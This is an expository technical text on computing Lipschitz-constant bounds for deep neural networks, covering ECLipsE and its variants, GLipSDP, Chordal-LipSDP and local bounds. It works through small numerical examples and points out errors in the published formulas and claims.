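These are the messenger matrices. If all of them have only positive eigenvalues, the multipliers are usable, and the only condition left is that M_(N−1) − F·W_NᵀW_N has no negative eigenvalue. The largest F that meets it gives

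```
L = √( largest eigenvalue of W_N M_(N−1)⁻¹ W_Nᵀ ).
```

*ECLipsE* proves that this sequence of small conditions is equivalent to the large test when that test requires strictly positive eigenvalues. For a network with five inputs and 69 hidden layers of 60 neurons, the large matrix has 4,145 rows, while the matrices in the recursion have at most 60.

### What the messenger matrix measures

For two real inputs, every S_k is at most zero. Since Δz_iᵀM_iΔz_i is the smallest value that ‖Δz_0‖² + S_1 + … + S_i can take for a given Δz_i, it follows that

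```
Δz_iᵀ M_i Δz_i ≤ ‖Δz_0‖².
```

If the input changes by at most 1, the change Δz_i in layer i lies inside the ellipsoid Δz_iᵀM_iΔz_i ≤ 1. Each half-axis of this ellipsoid has length 1/√μ, where μ is the corresponding eigenvalue of M_i, so the layer can change only a little in directions with large eigenvalues.

In the two-channel network from the first section, the best multipliers are 1/2 and 8. They give

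```
M_1 = diag(1/2 − 1/4, 8 − 4) = diag(0.25, 4),
```

an ellipse with half-axes 2 and 0.5. These are exactly the factors by which W_1 stretches the two channels. The second weight matrix halves the long axis and doubles the short one, so both end up with length 1 and the bound is 1, the exact constant. The product rule replaces the ellipse by a circle of radius 2 that contains it. Doubling the circle in the second channel gives 4.

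The paper's illustration shows each matrix as the image of the unit ball under it and treats containment of one image in another as equivalent to the matrix inequality. Containment implies the inequality, but the inequality guarantees containment only if the images are drawn using the square roots of the matrices. The algorithm doesn't depend on the illustration.

### Choosing the multipliers one layer at a time

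To choose Λ_i, ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program:

```
maximize c_i   such that   M_i − c_i·W_(i+1)ᵀW_(i+1) has no negative eigenvalue.
```

The unknowns are c_i and the multipliers of layer i, since M_(i−1) is already known. M_i contains products of these multipliers, so the program uses an equivalent matrix of twice the size in which the multipliers appear only linearly. The number √(1/c_i) is a bound for the map from the input to v_(i+1). Each step finds the best bound for the next layer, given the values chosen in earlier steps.

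With one hidden layer, this is the same problem as LipSDP-Neuron and gives the same answer. With more layers, the choice that is best for the next layer may not be best for the output. A network with one input x and two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons shows the loss:

```
W_1 = (1, 1)ᵀ     W_2 = I     W_3 = (1, 0).
```

Both neurons in the first hidden layer compute ReLU(x), the second hidden layer copies them, and the output uses only the first copy. The network computes ReLU(x), so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

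When ECLipsE chooses Λ_1, it uses W_2 but not W_3, and W_2 treats the two neurons alike. The unique best choice is to set both multipliers to 1, which gives the exact bound √2 for the map from x to v_2. The messenger matrix and its inverse are then

```
M_1 = [  3/4   −1/4 ]          M_1⁻¹ = [ 3/2   1/2 ]
      [ −1/4    3/4 ]                  [ 1/2   3/2 ]
```

The top left entry of the inverse shows that the ellipse lets the first neuron move by up to √(3/2), or about 1.22, for a unit change in x. No later multiplier can undo this, so the final bound is 1.22. A joint choice does better by setting the multipliers of the second neuron in each layer to zero and those of the first to 2. With F = 1 this leaves

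```
Q = (Δx − Δa)² + (Δa − Δb)²,
```

where a and b are the activations along the path to the output. This bound is 1.

The decomposition is exact, but the layer-by-layer choice is a heuristic, and its bounds are always valid but often too large. *ECLipsE* acknowledges this and describes the loss of tightness as unavoidable but minor. On deep networks, however, the loss is no longer minor. GLipSDP avoids it but needs more computation.

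### The closed form and what it optimizes

ECLipsE-Fast gives all neurons in a layer the same multiplier and computes it from a formula, without any semidefinite program. Let g_i be the largest eigenvalue of W_iM_(i−1)⁻¹W_iᵀ. Then

```
λ_i = 2/g_i.
```

This value maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of M_i, so it makes the longest half-axis of the ellipsoid as short as possible. It ignores the next weight matrix, as *ECLipsE* points out. In their later paper, Xu and Sivaranjani make the stronger claim that the same formula is the optimal solution of the small problem above with a shared multiplier, whenever one of each neuron's slope bounds is zero. That problem involves the next weight matrix, and the two-channel network is a counterexample to their claim.

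| Shared multiplier | M_1 | c_1 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (closed form) | diag(0.25, 0.484) | 0.121 | 2.87 |
| 16/17 (best) | diag(0.055, 0.886) | 0.221 | 2.125 |

The largest eigenvalue of W_1W_1ᵀ is 4, so the formula gives λ_1 = 2/4. This minimizes the larger half-axis, which is in the first channel, but the second weight matrix halves the first channel and doubles the second. Letting the first channel's half-axis grow from 2 to 4.25 therefore gives a smaller final bound, because it shrinks the second's from 1.44 to 1.06. The closed form is optimal when the next weight matrix stretches all directions equally, but not in general. The bound of 2.87 is still valid, because every usable choice of multipliers gives a valid bound.

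The formula also limits how much information the messenger matrix can carry. Substituting λ_i = 2/g_i into the recursion gives

```
M_i = (2/g_i)·I − (1/g_i²)·W_iM_(i−1)⁻¹W_iᵀ,
```

and all eigenvalues of this matrix lie between 1/g_i and 2/g_i. The longest half-axis of the ellipsoid is therefore at most √2 times the shortest. ECLipsE-Fast passes on something close to a ball, whatever the network does. It follows by induction that

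```
norm product / 2^((N−1)/2)  ≤  L  ≤  norm product.
```

The right-hand inequality guarantees that ECLipsE-Fast is never worse than the norm product for slopes between 0 and 1. The left-hand inequality limits its improvement on the norm product to a factor of √2, or about 1.41, per hidden layer. On the random networks with 60 neurons per layer from the previous section, the best LipSDP bound improves on the norm product by a factor of about 1.47 per layer, so ECLipsE-Fast could not have matched it. ECLipsE-Fast's improvement there was 1.28 per layer.

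### Slopes that are not between 0 and 1

When an activation function has a nonzero lower slope bound, the slope constraints of layer i also add a term to the diagonal block of z_(i−1). One therefore has to add this term before eliminating z_(i−1). With D_α and D_β again holding the slope bounds of the neurons in layer i, the recursion becomes

```
H_(i−1) = M_(i−1) + W_iᵀ D_α Λ_i D_β W_i
M_i     = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i (D_α + D_β) W_i H_(i−1)⁻¹ W_iᵀ (D_α + D_β) Λ_i.
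```

If every lower bound is 0 and every upper bound is 1, H_(i−1) equals M_(i−1) and the general recursion reduces to the earlier formula. Xu and Sivaranjani build three algorithms on the general recursion. Despite the names, the successor of ECLipsE-Fast is the variant called CF (closed form), not the one called Fast.

| How each layer's multipliers are chosen | Slopes from 0 to 1 | General slopes |
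|---|---|---|
| One per neuron, by a small semidefinite program | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Gen-Acc |
| One per layer, by a small semidefinite program | none | ECLipsE-Gen-Fast |
| One per layer, by a formula | ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE-Gen-CF |

For a layer with 60 neurons, Acc has 61 unknowns at each step and Fast has two. On the two-channel network, Acc gives 1, Fast gives 2.125 and CF gives 2.87.

CF requires one of each neuron's two slope bounds to be zero, so it extends any slope range that excludes zero until it reaches zero. For a leaky ReLU with slopes from 0.01 to 1, it uses 0 to 1. The result stays valid because the wider range still contains the true slopes, but the information in the original lower bound is lost. The formula does not apply when the slope bounds have opposite signs, as they do for SiLU over all inputs.

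The guarantee that every step has a solution also assumes that the slope bounds don't have opposite signs, but Acc and Fast don't need this assumption. If M_(i−1) has only positive eigenvalues, one can set all the multipliers of layer i to a small enough positive number. The extra term in H_(i−1) then cannot make an eigenvalue negative, and in M_i the positive term Λ_i outweighs the other term, which shrinks with the square of the multipliers. A usable choice therefore exists for SiLU too, although such small multipliers give a poor bound.

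Solvers sometimes return multipliers that fail the condition because of rounding. Xu and Sivaranjani's code checks each result and switches to a simpler variant if one fails. It can do this separately at each layer because the recursion works with any multipliers that leave M_i with positive eigenvalues. The code also caps the size of the multipliers to keep the arithmetic stable.

### Keeping the choice joint

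A semidefinite program can also solve for the matrices between the layers together with all the multipliers. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Xue, Lindemann and colleagues derived such a program from the pattern of zeros in the large matrix.

The matrix can be represented by a graph with one point for each row and a line between two points wherever the matrix may have a nonzero entry. Because each layer interacts only with its neighbours, the points for every two consecutive layers form a cluster in which all points connect to each other. The graph is chordal, meaning that every loop of four or more points has a line between two points that are not neighbours in the loop. By a theorem about chordal graphs, the matrix has no negative eigenvalues exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices, one for each cluster, that also have no negative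 eigenvalues.

For a network with three weight matrices and slopes from 0 to 1, the sum has two terms:

```
[ I             −½W_1ᵀΛ_1 ]          [ Y             −½W_2ᵀΛ_2        ]
[ −½Λ_1W_1      Λ_1 − Y   ]   and    [ −½Λ_2W_2      Λ_2 − F W_3ᵀW_3  ]
```

The first term covers z_0 and z_1, and the second covers z_1 and z_2. They overlap in the z_1 block, where the full matrix has Λ_1, and the unknown matrix Y determines how to divide that block between them.

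Eliminating z_0 from the first term leaves the condition that M_1 − Y has no negative eigenvalue. So Y can be the messenger matrix M_1 or any matrix below it, and a larger Y only makes the second condition easier to meet. Chordal-LipSDP and ECLipsE therefore use the same matrix between layers. ECLipsE computes it from already fixed multipliers, while Chordal-LipSDP determines it by optimizing the final bound over all layers together. The optimal bound from Chordal-LipSDP equals LipSDP's.

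Xue and colleagues tested 50 random networks with 5 to 50 layers of 10 to 50 neurons. Chordal-LipSDP was much faster than LipSDP from about 20 layers on, but not necessarily below 10, where setting up many small constraints takes more time than it saves. The method's parameter τ adds multipliers for pairs of neurons up to τ positions apart. Xue and colleagues report that raising τ from 0 to 6 lowered the estimates by at least a factor of ten. However, the first section showed that these pair constraints are wrong, so the lower estimates are not guaranteed bounds. Only τ = 0 is valid, which *ECLipsE* also notes in a footnote.

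In GLipSDP, Pauli and colleagues derive an equivalent set of conditions using control theory. They treat the layers as successive time steps of a system and look for a function at each step that limits how much a difference can still grow before the output. They restrict this function to the quadratic form ΔzᵀX_kΔz, where the X_k are the free matrices described in the second section. Apart from a common factor of ρ², X_k plays the same role as Y. They prove that splitting the LipSDP matrix in this way does not loosen the bound, and they point out the connection to chordal sparsity.

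The matrix passed between layers adds many more unknowns than the multipliers do. A layer with 60 neurons has 60 multipliers, but a symmetric 60-by-60 matrix adds 1,830 unknowns. With 120 neurons, the matrix adds 7,260. GLipSDP is therefore efficient for deep networks but computationally demanding for wide ones.

A compromise is to use fewer matrices and let each condition cover several layers. Pauli and colleagues tried this on networks with 32 layers. With 32 neurons per layer, the program ran fastest when the layers were split into eight groups of four. With 64 neurons per layer, it ran fastest with four groups of eight. The bound is the same for every grouping, because whole matrices still link the groups and the solver chooses those matrices jointly.

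### Convolution, pooling and skip connections

The chain of matrices can include different kinds of layers. Any layer can take part if a condition guarantees that its output change, measured by X_k, is no larger than its input change, measured by X_(k−1). GLipSDP provides such conditions for several types of layer, so it can be used for image classifiers.

For a convolutional layer, Pauli and colleagues describe the filter as a system that moves across the image with a small memory of the values it still needs. They also require X_k to weight every pixel in the same way, so a small matrix with one row per channel can represent it. The size of the condition then depends on the filter and the number of channels, but not on the size of the image. For a 3 × 3 filter with 16 input and 16 output channels, followed by ReLU, the condition has 96 rows, with 64 for the memory and 16 each for the input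 and output. If the same convolution were written as an ordinary layer on a 14 × 14 image, it would connect 3,136 inputs to 3,136 outputs, and the condition would have 6,272 rows.

The experiments used stacks of 2 to 16 convolutional layers trained on MNIST, with 14 × 14 images and 8 to 32 channels. LipSDP ran out of memory on all but the smallest. GLipSDP gave the same bounds as an earlier convolutional method that uses one large matrix, and its speed advantage over that method grew with depth.

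Requiring equal weights for all pixels can loosen the bound, unlike the split between layers. Treating the image as if it continued indefinitely can also loosen it, because this ignores what happens at the edges. On two versions of LeNet-5, a small classic image classifier, splitting the network and running LipSDP on the parts gave tighter bounds than running GLipSDP on the parts. LipSDP avoided both losses by handling each convolution as an ordinary layer. Running GLipSDP on the whole network gave tighter bounds than either split method.

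Pooling layers shrink an image by combining neighbouring pixels. Averaging over separate 2 × 2 squares has Lipschitz constant 1/2, so the condition is satisfied if X_(k−1) is a quarter of X_k. Taking the maximum over separate squares has constant 1, but both matrices must also be diagonal. The maximum may come from a different pixel in each channel, so a combination of channels can change in ways that no single pixel does.

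A residual layer adds its input to its output, so a connection skips the layers inside it, and the product rule cannot split the network within such a block. GLipSDP imposes one condition on the whole block and passes matrices only between blocks. On an 18-layer residual network without convolutions, its bound came very close to a lower bound that Pauli and colleagues found by testing inputs. On the two largest convolutional classifiers, GLipSDP ran out of memory on a laptop with 32 GB, so they had to split those networks into parts and multiply the parts' bounds.

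### What the joint choice is worth

The tables in Xu and Sivaranjani allow a direct comparison, since GLipSDP finds the best multipliers and ECLipsE chooses them in sequence for the same test. For the random networks with 60 neurons per layer, the bounds and times are:

| Layers | GLipSDP | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast | GLipSDP (seconds) | ECLipsE (seconds) | ECLipsE-Fast (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
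| 30 | 0.577 | 3.21 | 40.4 | 127 | 57 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.078 | 0.734 | 22.0 | 454 | 83 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 5.32 | 71.6 | 4,872 | 634 | 122 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 3.41 | 99.6 | 15,335 | 570 | 221 | 0.13 |
| 70 | 201 | 9,118 | 2,762,963 | 563 | 164 | 0.13 |

ECLipsE's bound is 5.6 times as large as GLipSDP's at 30 layers and 45 times as large at 70. This ratio grows steadily, by 5 to 6% per hidden layer. It grows at nearly the same rate in smaller networks with 60 neurons per layer, so at 5 layers ECLipsE's bound is only 20% larger. With 10 neurons per layer, the ratio grows faster, by 7 to 10% per layer.

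In exchange, ECLipsE was two to five times faster than GLipSDP. Xu and Sivaranjani ran ECLipsE on one laptop core but don't say how many cores GLipSDP used, so the true difference in computation may be larger or smaller.

Which method is practical depends on the network's width. Among networks with more than 60 neurons per layer, GLipSDP finished within the one-hour limit only on the smallest, which has 30 layers of 80 neurons. Its bound there was a quarter of ECLipsE's 6.626. The only time printed for GLipSDP at 80 neurons is 3,903 seconds, which is over an hour and appears in the column for 40 layers, presumably by mistake. ECLipsE finished on every network and took 771 seconds on the largest, which has 70 layers of 120 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast took 0.56 seconds on the same network.

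Splitting the matrix has little benefit for shallow networks. With 5 layers of 60 neurons each, LipSDP on the full matrix took 4 seconds and GLipSDP took 24. At the same width, GLipSDP became faster only between 20 and 25 layers. In their own tests, Pauli and colleagues found LipSDP faster up to about 8 layers.

The experiments in *ECLipsE* cover a wider range of sizes. On 40 random networks with 2 to 100 layers and 20 to 100 neurons per layer, running time grew linearly with depth. At 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron could not finish 30 layers within 15 minutes, and LipSDP-Layer could not finish 50. In another test with 50 layers, ECLipsE took more than 30 minutes once the width reached 300, while ECLipsE-Fast took under 16 seconds at a width of 1,000.

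The paper estimates that for n hidden layers of m neurons, computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. At the sizes in the later tables, ECLipsE's running time grows more slowly than this estimate. Doubling the width from 60 to 120 neurons at 70 layers multiplied the time by 4.7, whereas m⁴ growth would multiply it by 16.

On MNIST classifiers with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons, all the methods gave very similar bounds, as the amount of tightness lost per layer would suggest. ECLipsE-Fast is the sensible choice for such networks. On deep networks its bound is much looser than ECLipsE's, and at 70 layers it is about 300 times as large.

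LipDiff, another method for large networks, replaces the semidefinite program with an eigenvalue problem that runs on GPUs. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, its bounds were larger than the norm product for most networks with 40 or more layers, even with a data-centre GPU. Bounds that large are useless because the norm product takes almost no computation.

### Combining the two kinds of splitting

Splitting LipSDP-Neuron into ten-layer parts gave tighter bounds than ECLipsE on these networks because it loosens the bound more slowly with depth. With 60 neurons per layer, each cut loosens the bound by a factor of about 1.47, while ECLipsE's sequential choices loosen it by a factor of about 1.75 over ten layers. With shorter parts, ECLipsE would give the tighter bounds. At 70 layers, five-layer parts need 13 cuts, which at the same rate would loosen the bound by a factor of about 150, compared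 with 45 for ECLipsE.

The earlier experiments in *ECLipsE* only partly agree with this. They compare ECLipsE with LipSDP on 100-layer networks, split into parts of 3, 5 or 10 layers, and report that ECLipsE was more accurate for all three splits. That is plausible for parts of 3 and 5 layers but doesn't agree with the later results for parts of 10 layers.

The recursion also offers a way to improve a split bound. Suppose that a solver has chosen the multipliers of the first part jointly and found the value F_1, and that all slopes lie between 0 and 1. With the product rule's multiplier of 2F_1 for every neuron in the cut layer c, the messenger matrix there is

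```
M_c = 2F_1·I − F_1²·W_cM_(c−1)⁻¹W_cᵀ,
```

and none of its eigenvalues is below F_1, because F_1 is the value that the first part certified. The product rule in effect replaces M_c by F_1·I, the largest ball-shaped measure below it. Putting M_c itself in the corner of the next part's test, where the identity would otherwise stand, never gives a worse best bound than multiplying, and the test has the same number of rows. The parts can no longer run in parallel, since each one needs the matrix from the part before.

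## Bounds that hold only near a given input

A global Lipschitz bound has to allow for every slope of the activation function. Near a given input, a neuron's pre-activation usually stays within a small part of that function's domain, where the slopes vary less. For example, the slope of tanh can be anywhere between 0 and 1 overall, but it stays between about 0.03 and 0.18 when the pre-activation is between 1.5 and 2.5. A ReLU neuron whose pre-activation stays positive has a slope of exactly 1. Narrower slope bounds rule out some changes in a neuron's output that the global bound has to allow for, so the local Lipschitz bound can be smaller.

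An example is the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x from the first section. The global test gives a bound of 2 because it allows both neurons to be on at once. For inputs within 0.5 of x = 1, the first neuron is always on and the second is always off. Using those two known slopes gives a bound of 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant.

Narrowing the range of a neuron's slopes requires a bound on how far its pre-activation can move. This is itself a partial bound, from the whole input to one neuron. ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Xu and Sivaranjani's local method, computes these bounds and the multipliers in the same pass through the network.

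### Single-neuron bounds from the messenger matrix

Let the region be all inputs within Euclidean distance r of a center z_c. When the algorithm reaches layer i, it already has the messenger matrix M_(i−1), which satisfies Δz_(i−1)ᵀM_(i−1)Δz_(i−1) ≤ ‖Δz_0‖². Let w be the row of W_i that leads into neuron l, so that this neuron's pre-activation changes by wΔz_(i−1). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

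```
(wΔz_(i−1))² ≤ (w M_(i−1)⁻¹ wᵀ) · (Δz_(i−1)ᵀ M_(i−1) Δz_(i−1))
             ≤ (w M_(i−1)⁻¹ wᵀ) · ‖Δz_0‖².
```

The number w M_(i−1)⁻¹ wᵀ is the l-th diagonal entry of W_i M_(i−1)⁻¹ W_iᵀ. The diagonal of this matrix therefore contains the squared bound of every neuron in the layer, so there is no need to solve a separate semidefinite program for each neuron.

Only the diagonal entries of W_i M_(i−1)⁻¹W_iᵀ are needed. To get them, one can solve for M_(i−1)⁻¹W_iᵀ, multiply it entry by entry with W_iᵀ and add up each column. With 128 neurons in both layers, the entry-by-entry step takes 16,384 multiplications, compared with about 2.1 million for the full product.

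These bounds use multipliers that the algorithm chose for whole layers. Solving a separate problem for each neuron could give narrower ranges, but it would take one semidefinite program per neuron.

### One layer of the algorithm

For each hidden layer i, the algorithm does the following:

```
1. s = diagonal of W_i M_(i−1)⁻¹ W_iᵀ
2. range of neuron l:  (v_i at the center)_l ± r·√s_l
3. α_l, β_l = smallest and largest slope of φ on that range
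4. choose Λ_i with these slope bounds, then compute M_i
```

Step 4 is the multiplier problem from the previous section, with a separate pair of slope bounds for each neuron. Any of the three variants (Acc, Fast and CF) can solve it. The local method, unlike the global ones, needs the biases because they help determine the pre-activations at the center.

The network tanh(2·tanh(2x)), which has one neuron per layer, shows the effect for inputs within 0.25 of x = 1. The first pre-activation is 2x, so its Lipschitz bound is 2 and its range is 2 ± 0.5. The slope of tanh on that range is at most 0.181, so the bound for the first activation is 2 · 0.181 = 0.361. The second pre-activation is twice the first activation, so its bound is 0.723. Its value at the center is 1.928, so its range is 1.928 ± 0.181, where the slope of tanh is at most 0.114. The bound for the whole network is 0.723 · 0.114,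 or about 0.083.

The exact local constant is 0.073, while the global constant is 4. The narrow range in the first layer lowers the first slope and also narrows the second range, which lowers the second slope.

Step 3 needs the right formulas for the slopes. On a range from a to b they are:

| Activation | Smallest slope α | Largest slope β |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 if a ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | 0 if b ≤ 0, otherwise 1 |
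| Leaky ReLU | 1 if a ≥ 0, otherwise γ | γ if b ≤ 0, otherwise 1 |
| tanh | the smaller of the slopes at a and b | 1 if the range contains 0, otherwise the larger of the slopes at a and b |
| Sigmoid | the smaller of the slopes at a and b | 1/4 if the range contains 0, otherwise the larger of the slopes at a and b |
| ELU with γ = 1 | eᵃ if a < 0, otherwise 1 | eᵇ if b < 0, otherwise 1 |

Xu and Sivaranjani define the slope bounds correctly in general, but several of their explicit formulas are wrong. For tanh, they take the largest slope to be the one at the end of the range closer to zero, even when the range contains zero. On the range from −1 to 2 this gives 0.42, although the slope at zero is 1. Their ELU formulas give a slope of 1 everywhere when γ = 1. Both mistakes exclude slopes that occur, so they can make a bound too small. The formulas for ReLU and leaky ReLU are valid but don't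 depend on the range, so they use no local information. The formula for the center values also applies φ after W_i instead of before it, so the ranges are centered in the wrong place.

### Why the ranges can be trusted

At each layer, the procedure uses only the results of earlier layers, so it isn't circular even though the ranges depend on Lipschitz bounds and the bounds depend on slopes that come from the ranges.

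The bounds for the first layer are the lengths of the rows of W_1, which involve no slopes. Every input in the region is at most r from the center, so each first-layer pre-activation differs from its value at the center by at most r times its bound. For any two inputs in the region, a neuron's two pre-activations and all values between them lie in that neuron's range. By the mean value theorem, the ratio Δz/Δv lies between the smallest and largest slope on that range. The slope constraints of layer 1 therefore hold for this pair, and M_1 correctly limits the possible changes in layer 1.

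The same argument applies to each following layer. If the slope bounds of layers 1 to i−1 hold for every pair of inputs in the region, then M_(i−1) gives valid Lipschitz bounds for the neurons of layer i. These bounds give valid ranges, which give valid slope bounds for layer i. At the output, the largest eigenvalue of W_N M_(N−1)⁻¹ W_Nᵀ gives a bound for all pairs of inputs in the region, including pairs on opposite sides of the center.

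The proof holds for any valid ranges, whatever method produces them. If another method gives a narrower range for some neuron, the algorithm can use that range or the overlap of the two.

### Layers that become linear

In a small enough region, every ReLU or leaky ReLU neuron in a layer may keep a constant slope. The layer is then affine, meaning linear apart from a constant, and the algorithm merges it with the next one. With the slopes of layer i on the diagonal of D_i, the merged weight matrix is

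```
W_(i+1) D_i W_i.
```

Several such layers in a row combine exactly into a single matrix. This leaves fewer multiplier problems to solve and preserves cancellations between neurons, which could be lost in a chain of inequalities. If every hidden layer is affine on the region, the result is the norm of W_N D_(N−1)W_(N−1)···D_1W_1, the Jacobian at the center. This norm is the exact Lipschitz constant in the region.

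After a merge in the published pseudocode, the messenger matrix has to come from the last layer that wasn't merged. If the last hidden layer is affine, one also has to merge it into the output layer, a step the pseudocode leaves out.

More often, only some neurons in a layer have constant slopes. If neuron l has the constant slope s, its slope constraint becomes

```
λ(Δz − sΔv)² ≤ 0,
```

which forces Δz = sΔv. A larger multiplier only enforces this equation more strictly, so the multiplier problem has no upper limit for λ. A solver may return an enormous value, and over several layers the difference in scale between the multipliers causes rounding errors. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore leave these neurons out when they solve for the other multipliers. In Acc, they then give each of them a multiplier of 100 times the average of the others. This comes on top of the safeguards from the previous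 section, the check of each solution and the cap on the multipliers.

A finite multiplier makes the bound slightly looser. For one such neuron, the inverse of the messenger matrix is

```
s²·w M_(i−1)⁻¹ wᵀ + 1/λ,
```

while the exact value is the first term alone. Even a ReLU neuron that is always off counts as able to move by up to √(1/λ). Deleting such neurons avoids this slack.

### Narrower slopes and the computed bound

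Xu and Sivaranjani state a theorem that narrowing the slope bounds never worsens the best bound from the matrix test. The theorem is true, but their proof keeps the multipliers fixed, and with fixed multipliers the bound can get worse. For one neuron with both weights equal to 1 and slopes from 0 to 1, the best multiplier is 2, which gives F = 1. For slopes from 1/2 to 1, the same multiplier gives F = 7/8, so the bound rises from 1 to 1.07. Raising the multiplier to 4 restores F = 1.

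ECLipsE-Gen-Local chooses its multipliers layer by layer, so a local bound can be larger than a global one. In tests on 20 small ReLU networks with radius 1, the Acc bound was larger than the global ECLipsE bound on three networks and larger than the global LipSDP-Neuron bound on 11. With 15 layers of 10 neurons, for example, the Acc bound was 35.0, compared with 28.3 for global ECLipsE.

A global bound is also valid in every region, so one can run both methods and keep the smaller bound. One can also take the slope bounds from the local pass and then choose all the multipliers jointly, as GLipSDP does. By the theorem, the resulting bound is never looser than the best global bound from the same test.

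### What happens as the region shrinks

Xu and Sivaranjani tested the effect of the radius on three random networks with 5, 30 and 60 layers of 128 neurons. The activation function was leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 for negative numbers, and every weight matrix had a norm between 2 and 2.5. They kept the center fixed and reduced the radius from 5 to 1/3125. The bounds for the 30-layer network were:

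| Radius | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,804,000 | 2,201,000 | 20,620,000 |
| 1 | 938,200 | 1,849,000 | 18,110,000 |
| 1/5 | 84,710 | 660,300 | 11,970,000 |
| 1/25 | 0.00903 | 67,540 | 6,010,000 |
| 1/125 | 0.00211 | 0.00693 | 2,672,000 |
| 1/625 | 0.00221 | 0.00284 | 1,296,000 |
| 1/3125 | 0.00154 | 0.00154 | 600,800 |

The norm product of this network is about 3 × 10¹⁰. (The paper's appendix labels the table as having five layers, but its values match the 30-layer network in the main text.)

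At the smallest radius, Acc and Fast both give 0.00154, which equals the norm of the gradient at the center. No valid local bound can be smaller than that norm, so 0.00154 is the exact Lipschitz constant in the region. One would expect this equality when every neuron keeps its slope and all the layers merge. At radius 1/625, both variants reach the gradient norm of 0.235 for the 5-layer network and 6.32 × 10⁻⁶ for the 60-layer network.

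The Acc bound drops abruptly between radius 1/5 and 1/25. For 30 layers it falls by a factor of more than nine million, and for 60 layers it falls from 9.3 × 10¹¹ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. This is probably because a wide range leaves a neuron's slope undetermined, which loosens the bounds for the next layer and widens its ranges too. Below some radius, enough early neurons keep their slopes to stop this growth, and the effect compounds over the many layers of a deep network.

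The tests on larger ELU networks, all at radius 1, show a similar split. Of the 20 Acc bounds, 12 are below 0.01 and eight are above 50, with none in between. Even at the same radius, a local bound can be tiny or huge depending on the network and center.

The Acc bound for 30 layers rises by about 5% when the radius shrinks from 1/125 to 1/625, although the paper describes the bounds as falling steadily with the radius. This is possible because the multipliers aren't optimal. The bound for the larger ball, 0.00211, also holds for the smaller one.

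A convex region can be covered with smaller convex pieces, and the largest of their bounds then holds for the whole region, because the straight line between any two inputs in the region is covered by the pieces. But these networks have five inputs, and comparing volumes shows that covering a ball of radius 1 takes at least 25⁵, or almost 10 million, balls of radius 1/25.

### Why the closed form stays so high

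The CF variant's bound is always far above the gradient norm. At radius 1/3125, it is 44 times the gradient norm for 5 layers, 390 million times for 30 layers and about 9 × 10¹⁸ times for 60 layers.

This happens because CF replaces every positive lower slope with zero, as the previous section described. For a leaky ReLU neuron that is always on, the algorithm has established that the slope is exactly 1, but CF widens this back to the range from 0 to 1. In an appendix, Xu and Sivaranjani show that the replacement removes the term λ_i W_iᵀD_αD_βW_i from the matrix, where D_α and D_β contain the refined slope bounds. This term is small when the lower slopes are close to zero and large for neurons that are on.

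Merging affine layers avoids the problem, but it takes only one undecided neuron to prevent a merge. Take inputs within 0.5 of x = 1 and let

```
z_1 = z_2 = ReLU(x),     z_3 = ReLU(x − 1),     v = z_1 − z_2 + 0.1·z_3.
```

The first two neurons are always on and cancel, so the exact constant is 0.1. With their slopes set to 1, the matrix test gives bounds arbitrarily close to 0.1. But the third neuron switches at x = 1, so the layer doesn't merge, and CF allows all three neurons any slope from 0 to 1. With slope 1 for z_1 and z_3 and slope 0 for z_2, v changes by 1.1 times the change in x, so the CF bound is at least 1.1. In a deep network, such a loose bound also widens the ranges computed for later layers, leaving more of their neurons undecided.

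### Reusing the slope bounds at a hidden layer

After a local pass, every hidden neuron has refined slope bounds. How the activations at layer p change determines whether these bounds are valid in the test for a part that starts at layer p, with the identity in the corner as before.

A local certificate is valid if both activation vectors come from inputs in the region. All later pre-activations then lie in their ranges, so every slope constraint holds, and the test bounds the change in v_q by the change in z_p. A global certificate covers all pairs of vectors at layer p.

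It can fail if someone changes some of the neurons by hand. Bounds for a set K of hidden neurons require the rest of the layer to stay fixed, and often no two inputs in the region produce such a change. Suppose that

```
z_1 = z_2 = ReLU(x)     and     v = z_1 − z_2 − 1,
```

followed by another ReLU, with x close to 1. Every input gives v = −1, so the algorithm correctly finds that the second ReLU is always off, with slope 0. Using this slope for the part that starts at z_1 gives a bound of zero for the effect of z_1 on ReLU(v). But raising z_1 alone from 1 to 3 changes v from −1 to 1, which turns the neuron on and raises its output from 0 to 1.

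To fix this, one defines a region at the cut and recomputes the ranges. The region is centered on z_p, the activations at the original center, and one chooses how far the neurons in K may move from there. The algorithm then starts with the identity at layer p. In the example, if z_1 may move by up to 2, v ranges from −3 to 1, so the slope of the second ReLU is undecided and the bound is 1. If z_1 may move by only 0.5, v stays between −1.5 and −0.5, and the bound of zero is correct.

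This covers changes made by hand at one input. If the input may also vary, the region at the cut has to contain everything that both kinds of change can produce together. The simplest choice is a ball. If L_p is a Lipschitz bound for the map from the input to z_p, and the neurons in K may move by up to ρ, a radius of L_p·r + ρ is enough. The ball can be larger than necessary. With x within 0.5 of 1 and ρ = 0.25, its radius is about 0.96, which gives v a range of −1 ± 1.35, so the second ReLU looks undecided.

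A tighter method treats the two kinds of change separately. For each neuron, it takes the range that the inputs alone produce and widens it by ρ times the partial bound from K to that neuron. It then uses the slopes on the widened range in the calculation for the next layer. In the example, v ranges over −1 ± 0.25, so the neuron is certain to stay off. The earlier induction still works because each partial bound uses only the widened ranges of earlier layers.

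*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* describes hidden activations more precisely than a ball can. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and encloses the activations that nearby inputs produce in a zonotope. This is a set of the form

```
center + a_1·g_1 + a_2·g_2 + …     with every a_j between −1 and 1.
```

Its directions g_j are columns of the Jacobian multiplied by the size of the input change, plus a remainder that covers the linear approximation error and any omitted columns. In the example, the only direction is a multiple of (1, 1), so z_1 and z_2 change by the same amount and v stays at −1. Like the original ranges, such a set covers only changes that come from the input. Including a change in z_1 alone requires adding the direction (1, 0).

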